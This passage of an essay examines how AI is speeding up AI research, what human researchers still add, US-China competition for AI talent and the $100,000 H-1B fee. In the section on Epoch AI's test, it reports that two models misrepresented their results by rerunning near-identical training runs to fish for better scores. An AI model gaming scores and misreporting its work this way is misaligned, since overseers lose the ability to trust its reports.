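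Immigration also affects automation. Katja Mann and Dario Pozzoli found that low-skill immigration to Denmark slowed the adoption of robots, as summarized in IZA's *Immigration or automation?* (2022). Similarly, in the substitute case, 10 percent more immigrants reduce AI use by 2.2 percent.

Skilled visa holders probably cushion natives less than the immigrants in Chopra and Mukherji's study did. Among people with at least some college education, the two researchers found no clear sign that immigrants responded to robots more than natives did. An H-1B worker also needs a new employer to file a petition before changing jobs, which makes moving harder. The number of new arrivals responds to demand only when employers want fewer visas than the law allows, as they did after the dot-com bust, when immigration fell along with the demand for programmers. Employers still use up today's cap, so if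 AI reduced demand for developers moderately, about as many new visa holders would arrive as before.

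## What human researchers add when AI does research

In Bound and colleagues' simulation, most of the gain to other US workers came from inventions that spread between firms. Many people can use an idea at once, so a good researcher can be worth far more to a country than their salary. AI now does part of the research, especially research on AI itself, so the case for admitting foreign researchers depends on what human researchers still add.

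### How economists model discovery

Economists usually explain the pace of discovery by how much effort goes into research and how much people already know. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard version of the model. For small changes, measured in percent, it comes to:

change in speed of discovery = *λ* × change in research effort + *φ* × change in existing knowledge

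The number *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. The number *φ* measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and a field needs ever more effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

Suppose both numbers are 0.5 and a country permanently adds 10 percent more researchers. It makes discoveries about 5 percent faster at first. As the easier ideas run out, its growth rate falls back to what it would have been, but its stock of knowledge ends up about 10 percent larger than it would have been without them.

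In this model, immigrant scientists and AI agents both add to research effort. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and starts running agents that do the work of another 9,000. Its research effort is now ten times as large, and if *λ* is 0.5, it makes discoveries about three times as fast. But adding one more researcher now increases the rate of discovery by only about a third as much as before.

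Research also needs equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a similar equation to technology in general and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because pay makes up about 70 percent of US research spending. With that weight, doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, without adding laboratories raises research effort by about 62 percent.

### When compute gets cheaper

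In AI research, the main equipment is *compute*, the processing power that runs experiments and AI agents. Whether cheaper compute makes researchers more or less valuable depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 100 units of compute, which start out equally important. Compute then gets 75 percent cheaper and the company spends the same amount on it, so it now has 400 units. *λ* is 0.5 throughout the table. The last column shows the change in how much one more researcher would speed up discovery.

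| How easily compute replaces people | Research effort | Speed of discovery | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (*σ* = 0.5) | +60% | +26% | +102% |
| Fairly easy (*σ* = 2) | +125% | +50% | 0% |
| Very easy (*σ* = 5) | +140% | +55% | −23% |

If compute can't easily replace researchers, the company has more compute than its staff can use well, so another researcher is worth twice as much. If it can, the compute does the work another researcher would have done.

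The dividing line is 1/(1 − *λ*), which is 2 here. It plays the same role as customers' response to cheaper software in the model of developers' pay. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, *λ* would be 1, and cheaper compute would raise the value of another researcher by about 19 percent even in the bottom row.

The result also depends on what the company does with the compute. If it keeps the same amount for experiments and uses the rest to run agents that do everything 100 more researchers could, people and agents compete for the same experiments. Another researcher is then worth 62 percent less if thinking and experiments are hard to substitute for each other (*σ* = 0.5), and 23 percent less if they are very easy to substitute (*σ* = 5). Researchers therefore gain from scarce experiments only as long as agents can't do their whole job.

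### Why estimates from AI companies conflict

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ*, which measures how easily companies can swap compute for researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that when researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher. Their estimate was 2.58, which means the two are fairly easy to swap.

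Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. Because of this growth, a test on a model close to a company's best needs more compute every year. When they counted these tests instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, people and experiments can't replace each other at all.

Both answers rest on the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of research costs over these years. Compute was getting cheaper relative to researchers, so by that comparison the falling share suggests that companies were replacing people with compute. But large tests were getting more expensive relative to researchers, and if that is the right comparison, the falling share suggests that companies needed the tests and couldn't use people instead.

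The data are too rough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version holds training compute constant, so under this assumption research compute is constant too. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends only on how headcounts moved with prices, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. The other estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 in data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently.

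These figures also come from years when people did nearly all the thinking. They measure how well compute for experiments replaced researchers, so they can't show how well AI agents replace them.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, produced the best outside evidence on what happens inside an AI company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

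METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

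METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80 percent is too high. He models progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the speed of research with labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor. A company also has a reason to buy more compute when its researchers become more productive, and Tadepalli calculates that this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

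Tadepalli's point about compute is sound, but the split is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI deserves some of the credit for what the compute achieved. The formula also sets *σ* at 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, though Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation.

The amount of code that researchers write is a less reliable sign of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this means each researcher's output at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, one common formula gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times the earlier output. But the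 amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of finished software, as Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub.

In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran a record number each, on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's researchers were also using its coding agent more and had more compute, so the record doesn't show which of the two mattered.

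### Choosing experiments

Agents at AI companies work under researchers who decide what to try. Several teams have tested models on parts of the research job to see how much those decisions still depend on people.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. The two researchers wrote eight problems typical of AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

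The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same result. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. A model can therefore become far quicker at matching an expert's answer without getting much better than the expert. If both trends continued for a year, models would become 16 times as efficient, while the quality of their results would rise by about three-quarters.

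These problems also had a clear score that the model could use to check whether it was improving, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. The comparison with experts was somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts had seen the score.

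Jaffe and Sherburn found no ideas missing from the published literature in 540 submissions by models. But they found none in the experts' submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent something. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

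### Inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could invent a new way of training AI (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused older techniques and achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how slowly its version trained. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

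Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still fell short of it.

The comparison is harsh because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given the same chip time wouldn't have matched it either. The test also covers only one method. The misleading write-ups are still a problem whatever the score, because someone has to check the work before a company can rely on it.

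### Running a whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and rented chips.

Both agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

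The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', then abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't have settled the matter. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

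Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. But a different model with different software failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

### The work that still needs people

Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a known score. If most comes from improving scores, agents can already do much of the work, which would help explain how Anthropic sped up while agents still fail at whole projects. People choose the problems and define success, and agents do most of the work in between.

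Agents seem weakest at choosing the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own questions and wrote five complete papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for the researchers' agreement with one another.

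These tests suggest that AI research still needs people for four kinds of work: choosing questions that matter, inventing methods when no score measures progress, deciding whether an idea has failed or needs a better test, and checking what agents report. But the tests cover only some of the more than sixty tasks that Epoch AI lists in AI research, and companies have released stronger models since Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments.

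Few visas seem to go to people who do this work, because even the big technology companies mostly sponsor software developers. But a job title is a poor guide to how much judgment a job involves, since a software developer may choose experiments and a research scientist may mostly run them.

### More valuable now, or soon worth less

Suppose a research project requires ten tasks, each of which takes a researcher a month. Without agents, the researcher finishes 1.2 projects a year. If agents do eight of the tasks at almost no cost, the researcher finishes six projects a year, and if agents do nine, the researcher finishes twelve. Once agents can do all ten, the company no longer needs the researcher, unless the researcher will work for what it costs to run the agents.

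*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI on AI research. Better AI does its own tasks more cheaply, which makes the people doing the remaining tasks more valuable, and it also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

Some people conclude from this that a small number of researchers matter more than ever, because each now directs a large amount of computing and many agents. Others conclude that researchers' value will soon fall, because agents are quickly learning the remaining tasks. Both can be true at different times, so the disagreement is mostly about how long researchers will stay this valuable.

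To see why this matters for immigration, suppose a researcher's work is worth twice as much per year as it is today until AI agents take over, and nothing afterwards. The table gives each person's total contribution in years of work at today's value.

| When the person can start | Agents take over at the end of 2028 | Agents take over at the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 (already allowed to work) | 4 | 20 |
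| October 2027 (wins a visa in the next lottery) | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| Mid-2032 (starts a doctorate in 2027) | 0 | 9 |

If agents take over research at the end of 2028, a nine-month wait for a visa removes more than a third of a researcher's contribution, and a new doctoral student graduates too late to contribute. Students do some research before they graduate, so counting their contribution as zero is a slight underestimate. If agents take over in 2036, the wait hardly matters and the doctorate is well worth doing.

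The argument that a few researchers matter more than ever therefore applies to people who already have the training and can start within months. It also depends on their early work having lasting effects. Without AI, an ordinary researcher would contribute ten years of work by the end of 2036, while someone whose value doubles for two years and then disappears would contribute the equivalent of four. Admitting the second person is the better choice only if their early work achieves something that AI agents wouldn't have done a year later, such as changing which company leads or how safely it builds its models.

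The argument that researchers' value will soon fall depends on agents learning to choose problems and judge evidence within a few years, and on compute not running short first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He also notes that one forecaster was too cautious in expecting AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

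There are good reasons to expect a longer wait. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists people, data and several uses of compute as possible limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, agents alone can't set off runaway progress with a fixed amount of compute unless ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows, which the two researchers consider implausible. The extrapolation also relies on internal measures that may reveal little about how well agents choose good problems, their weakest skill in the tests.

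Whenever AI automates AI research, it may take longer to automate sciences that rely on physical experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies data from real-world experiments as a possible bottleneck even if agents overcome their current weaknesses. An AI agent can run a training experiment on a rented chip, but a chemist may still have to make and test a compound. A doctorate that starts in 2027 is therefore probably a safer investment in laboratory science than in AI research.

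## Competition between countries for AI researchers

If AI agents need several more years to learn how to choose problems and judge evidence, today's researchers will affect which countries build the best models. Governments already compete for them. China introduced a visa for young scientists in October 2025, and European governments have set aside money for researchers who might leave the United States, where hiring from abroad has become harder.

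### Where the leading researchers work

The most quoted count of elite AI researchers is based on papers at NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), the largest AI gathering, which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang count anyone with a paper at the 2025 conference as elite and treat the country of a person's first degree as their origin. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors through career histories. Researchers enter these histories themselves on the submission site, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

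| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 57% | 69% |

China's share grew because Chinese universities produced more of the world's authors and because more of those authors stayed in China. The two changes contributed about equally. American visa policy has little influence over the first but can affect the second. If the share staying in China had remained at 57 percent and everyone who left had gone to the United States, the United States would still be ahead, by about 41 percent to 34.

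Ma and Yang also report 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares how many live in each country after moves made over whole careers, though some press accounts, including IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), describe it as people moving in opposite directions. The ratio is also partly a result of the sample, which contains more than four times as many people of Chinese origin as of American origin. Even if both groups were equally likely to move to the other country, the ratio would be above 4 to 1.

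The Economist checked this estimate with a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, written by almost 4,000 people. It found that 37 percent of authors were in China and 32 percent in the United States, so China probably does lead, though by a little less than first estimated.

Conference authors may not be the right people to count. Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little, so the count may miss many of the people who build the strongest models. The conference's more than 25,000 authors also include many competent students who happened to be on a good team.

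Other definitions of talent put different countries first. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts developers as well as researchers, still puts the United States first. *Talent in, talent out*, an analysis of online professional profiles by the European think tank interface, finds that the United States and India supply the most AI talent. A count of everyone with AI skills helps in judging how fast companies will adopt the technology, but the conference count, despite its flaws, is a better guide to who builds frontier models.

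### Immigrants at American AI companies

By The Economist's count, about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions, including universities, earned their first degree in China, and the same share earned theirs in the United States. Roughly two-thirds therefore earned theirs outside the United States. Counting by first degree misses immigrants who came to the country as children or for college.

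Evidence about particular companies comes from a few star hires or from lists that mix researchers with other staff. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list included designers, marketers and managers, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

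Immigrants are also common among founders. Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found at least one immigrant founder at 25 of the 42 American companies on that year's Forbes list of top AI startups. This 60 percent figure can overstate immigrants' share of founders, because a company with one immigrant among five founders counts the same as one founded entirely by immigrants. Still, immigrants are only about 14 percent of the US population, as Lawfare notes, and non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields.

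These shares show how much American AI companies now depend on foreigners, but not how much worse the companies would be without them, because some of the jobs would have gone to Americans, as in the H-1B studies. Frontier AI researchers are harder to replace than programmers, though, because there are millions of programmers and few people anywhere have trained a frontier model.

### Who stays and who goes home

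The best evidence on whether Chinese researchers leave the United States is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), which tracked a sample of researchers with papers at the 2019 conference. At the time, 100 of them had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

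Of the ten who returned to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and two founded startups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American startups now use.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already settled, but newer graduates seem more likely to go home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree, The Economist found that 12 percent worked in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, since a returnee at a Chinese university has more reason to keep publishing than a classmate at OpenAI. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports a milder shift in the same direction. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American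 science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, and the rate has since fallen to about 83 percent.

Chinese researchers aren't unusual in leaving the United States. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) tracked graduates of all nationalities for up to 15 years through the addresses on their publications and found that about a quarter eventually left the country.

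Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Eighty had worked or studied in the United States, and most of those are now in China. The loss looks much larger in this sample because people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China. The sample leaves out Chinese graduates who stayed in the United States, so it can't show what share of them return.

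Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145, a little over half, had never worked or studied outside China. The other 126 had, and the 80 with American experience were the company's most cited group. These figures contradict the popular account, found in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, that the team was educated entirely in China. Still, a team with that many people who had never worked or studied abroad can build a model that competes with American ones.

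### Fewer arrivals

The United States keeps most of the researchers it has, but it is attracting fewer new ones. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year. For every 100 who came in 2017, about 55 came the year before last and 11 came last year. The latest drop is so steep that I'd want a second source before basing a forecast on it. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that moves by AI specialists fell 12 percent worldwide in 2025.

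*Beyond Ethics* (2025) cites figures showing that the number of new international students arriving in the United States also fell, by 19 percent between August 2024 and August 2025. August is the month when most of them come. Arrivals fell 44 percent from India and 12 percent from China. These figures cover all subjects, but if AI students followed the same pattern, companies would have fewer foreign master's graduates to hire in about 2027 and fewer foreign PhDs in the early 2030s.

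Reports of people going home became common in 2026. Liu's *The returnees* (2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers moving back to China, and CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) says that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. It is too early to confirm a wave of departures from the conference counts because, as IANS notes, many of the people counted chose where to study or work years ago, before the latest visa rules and cuts to research funding.

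Visa policy is only one of the reasons people give for Chinese researchers staying in or returning to China. Chinese companies now train frontier models, so ambitious researchers no longer have to emigrate to do that work. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites family responsibilities, which a better American visa would not remove. The one-child policy left about 150 million only children. The oldest are now in their thirties and forties, with aging parents and no siblings to help care for them.

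The best-known survey of where AI researchers would like to live was published in 2021, before ChatGPT and before Chinese companies had models as good as their current ones. Records of what researchers have done since are a better guide to where they want to live now.

### What rivals offer, and who has accepted

China's K visa took effect on October 1, 2025. It is open to foreigners who have at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a recognized institution, or who teach or do research at one (Shanghai Municipal Government, *K visa launched to attract STEM talent*, 2025). Applicants don't need an employer. The older R visa was for specialists China had decided it needed (Takshashila Institution, *The Talent Pill, Red or Blue?*, 2025).

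The official description of China's K visa lists academic exchange, business and starting a company as permitted activities but does not mention an ordinary job, although commentators often call the visa China's answer to the H-1B. There is also little sign that anyone is using it. When Domino Theory called the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo for *China's immigration policy is opening up in theory*, both advised people who wanted to reach China soon not to apply for it. Wilde (2025), in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, found in late December that very little had happened since the launch.

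China has succeeded by keeping its own researchers and bringing back those who left. The Economist describes the state's Qiming Plan, which offers returning researchers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Foreign researchers remain rare. By Ma and Yang's figures, well under a tenth of the elite researchers working in China earned their first degree in another country.

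In July 2023, Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people who held H-1B visas in the United States, and applicants filled the quota within two days. Canadian firms had already gained from the American immigration restrictions of 2017. But in 2025 Canada fell from the top three to seventh in BCG's ranking of destinations for skilled people, so restrictions in a neighboring country don't guarantee a lasting gain.

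Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, though most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body. The European Union has a $585 million fund for seven-year research grants, and France has put up $100 million to attract researchers from the United States, according to BestHub's *Why the US AI Talent Edge Is Crumbling*, which summarizes a BCG article. If a researcher and their equipment cost $250,000 a year, the European fund would support about 330 people across all the sciences for seven years. That could transform a few departments, but it is far fewer than the thousands of foreign AI researchers who work in America.

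Some signs point to movement toward Europe. Germany is catching up with Britain in frontier AI talent, according to interface, and Ma and Yang judge that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a workplace since 2022. But Europe keeps only 60 percent of the researchers it educates, compared with 89 percent for the United States and 77 percent for South Korea. Singapore may be a better example for a small country, since both of its main universities are now among the 20 institutions with the most elite researchers.

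### Does talent decide the race?

Ma and Yang call the contest over AI models essentially a contest for talent. If they are right, a researcher who moves from China to the United States counts twice as much as an American recruit who would otherwise have gone into finance, because China also loses a researcher.

American companies still have the best AI models, although China now has more elite researchers as measured by conference papers. Part of the explanation is that this measure misses researchers in secretive labs. The rest is probably compute and money. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the United States has a large advantage in advanced chips, and that Google and Meta have far more users worldwide than their Chinese rivals.

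Chips also affect how much a researcher is worth in each place. In the previous section's example, quadrupling a company's compute doubled the value of an extra researcher if compute was a poor replacement for people, and cut it by about a quarter if compute was a very good one. So if compute is a poor replacement, a researcher who moves from China to an American lab with more chips helps America more than the move hurts China. The move also speeds up AI progress worldwide, which is a drawback for a government that wants slower development. If compute is a very good replacement, America gains less than China loses.

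When researchers publish their ideas or companies let anyone download their models, it matters little which country employs the inventor. Kaiming He and colleagues developed residual networks, a design that nearly every generative AI model now uses, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. They published it, so American companies could use it at once. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind. Yang earned his doctorate in the United States, and his Chinese company makes the Kimi models, which American startups use.

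Much of what makes a training run succeed is unpublished know-how gained from experience, such as which warning signs to ignore, or which trick failed last year and why. People carry it from job to job, and it rarely appears in a paper. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a Singapore-based researcher, calls this the "tacit layer" and expects it to stop moving between countries as visas, export controls and security reviews get stricter. Li thinks famous scientists and founders will still find ways to cross borders, but students and mid-career engineers will not.

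Weather forecasting offers a precedent. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes how countries raced to forecast the weather by computer after the Second World War. Progress depended on a small group of researchers and moved with them, as when several Japanese graduate students went to America. The researchers also needed computers, which only a few places had. AI today seems to depend on the same combination of talent and computing power, with talent mattering more between countries that both have enough chips.

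If agents take over most research within two or three years, China's large supply of students will matter much less than who works at the frontier companies now. If that takes ten years, China will be in a strong position regardless of visa policy, because it educates 57 percent of elite AI researchers.

### The case for keeping some researchers out

The security objection to recruiting foreign AI researchers is that they could take a company's know-how abroad. A frontier company's methods may be worth more than any single employee's work, and one person with access can copy them. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while building a business in China. Chinese law requires citizens to help the state's intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in China may be vulnerable to pressure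 even if they don't want to cooperate. China also treats its experts as a strategic asset. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travel to the United States.

The case for hiring a researcher from a country whose government is trying to obtain AI technology is strongest when good substitutes are scarce, and weak for routine jobs. As a rough illustration, suppose a serious leak would cost a company as much as 300 researchers produce in a year. If the job would otherwise go unfilled, hiring the researcher is worthwhile as long as the chance that they cause such a leak is below 1 in 300 a year. If the company could instead hire someone 20 percent less productive, the better candidate is worth hiring only if they add less than 1 in 1,500 a year to the risk. Both the cost of a leak and the odds are guesses, but the second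 threshold is fairly demanding.

The usual reply is that excluding researchers gives a rival country their expertise, and the 2019 group offers some support for this. Ten of the 100 went to China voluntarily. A policy that pushed out 87 of the others would have sent China many more equally skilled people, several with years of experience at Google or Nvidia. American institutions would also have lost about a third of their NeurIPS authors if the policy had applied to everyone with a first degree from China.

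Suspicion of Chinese researchers does harm even without a ban. Sheehan and Zhuang report that prosecutors charged Chinese researchers in the United States during the first Trump administration, and that many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. More recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions, according to The Economist.

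The effect of immigration restrictions on security depends on what a researcher already knows. A 22-year-old applying for a doctorate knows no company secrets, so refusing that person a visa protects nothing today, and China will probably educate them anyway. Yet American rules fall heavily on this group. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that support China's military, and Ma and Yang think tighter rules for graduate students are one reason that more Chinese researchers stay home. Ma has called for the United States to revoke the proclamation, according to ifeng. But sending home an engineer who has spent three years on a frontier company's training methods would be the quickest way to pass on that know-how. It is safer to keep the engineer and limit what any one employee can copy.

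Limits on access also protect against Americans who sell secrets for money. But frontier companies move fast partly because staff share ideas freely, and strict limits would slow them down. I think that slowdown is worth accepting for the few methods that give a company its lead, but not for the rest.

### A separate route for AI scientists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that, to compete with China, the United States should make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate and handle their cases separately from wider immigration policy. Disputes about the southern border have little to do with a few thousand researchers, but they can hold up any bill that covers both issues.

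The proposal fits the evidence on exceptional researchers better than a larger H-1B cap would, since most capped visas go to ordinary software jobs. A small program could also vet each person properly, which would address part of the security objection. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as an AI scientist. A rule based on conference papers would admit thousands of students and exclude an engineer whose employer doesn't let staff publish. Companies could get around a rule based on job titles by renaming their programmers' jobs. Letting a few frontier companies choose would be fast and probably accurate, but it would give them a hiring advantage over universities, startups and the government's safety evaluators, who need the same people.

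## Choosing and pricing visas when the future of the work is uncertain

Even with a separate route for AI scientists, most applicants for skilled visas would still compete for a limited number of places, often to do work that AI may take over before their visas expire. A government can choose among them by chance, salary, price, occupation or reputation. The United States has changed its methods several times since September 2025, and employers' responses give some early evidence of each method's effects.

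### The $100,000 payment

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with a new H-1B petition. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) described the requirement as covering any new petition, including those from the next lottery. The government later exempted people already in the country who can extend or change their status there, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *US Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision*. A company could therefore avoid the payment by hiring a foreign graduate of an American university instead of an equally good engineer in Bangalore.

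Trump justified the payment mainly by accusing IT outsourcing firms of abusing the visa. According to the proclamation (Federal Register 2025), the share of H-1B workers in IT jobs rose from 32 percent in fiscal 2003 to more than 65 percent in recent years. Fiscal 2003 was near the bottom of the technology slump, so the comparison exaggerates the long-run rise. The proclamation also cites an increase in the foreign share of computer and mathematical workers, from 17.7 percent in 2000 to 26.1 percent in 2019, but this doesn't show whether Americans lost jobs as a result.

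Federal judges reached opposite conclusions about the payment. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued to block it, lost in a Washington, D.C. court in December 2025, and appealed. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorkin in Massachusetts struck the payment down in a case brought by 20 states. He ruled that it was a tax, which only Congress can impose, and that it also violated the law on how agencies make rules, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*.

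The government appealed, and on July 24 a federal appeals court in Boston refused to suspend Sorkin's ruling during the appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, Reuters). JURIST describes the July decision as a denial of the appeal itself, but the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026).

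On September 18, 2026, Trump extended the requirement to September 21, 2027, but USCIS can't collect the money while Sorkin's ruling stands. DHS intends to resume collecting it if a higher court reverses the ruling. An employer planning to hire from abroad next year therefore doesn't know whether the visa will cost a few thousand dollars or more than $100,000.

Few employers paid the $100,000 fee while it was required. The government approved more than 700 petitions that came with the payment, according to Legal 500, and those payments would have raised a little over $70 million. Requests to process new H-1B workers at consulates fell by almost 97 percent, according to White House figures in IANS's *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee, targets layoffs* (2026). Employers could hire foreign graduates already in the country without paying the fee, and some may have been waiting for the courts to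 rule, so the drop doesn't prove that a foreign engineer is worth less than $100,000 to most employers.

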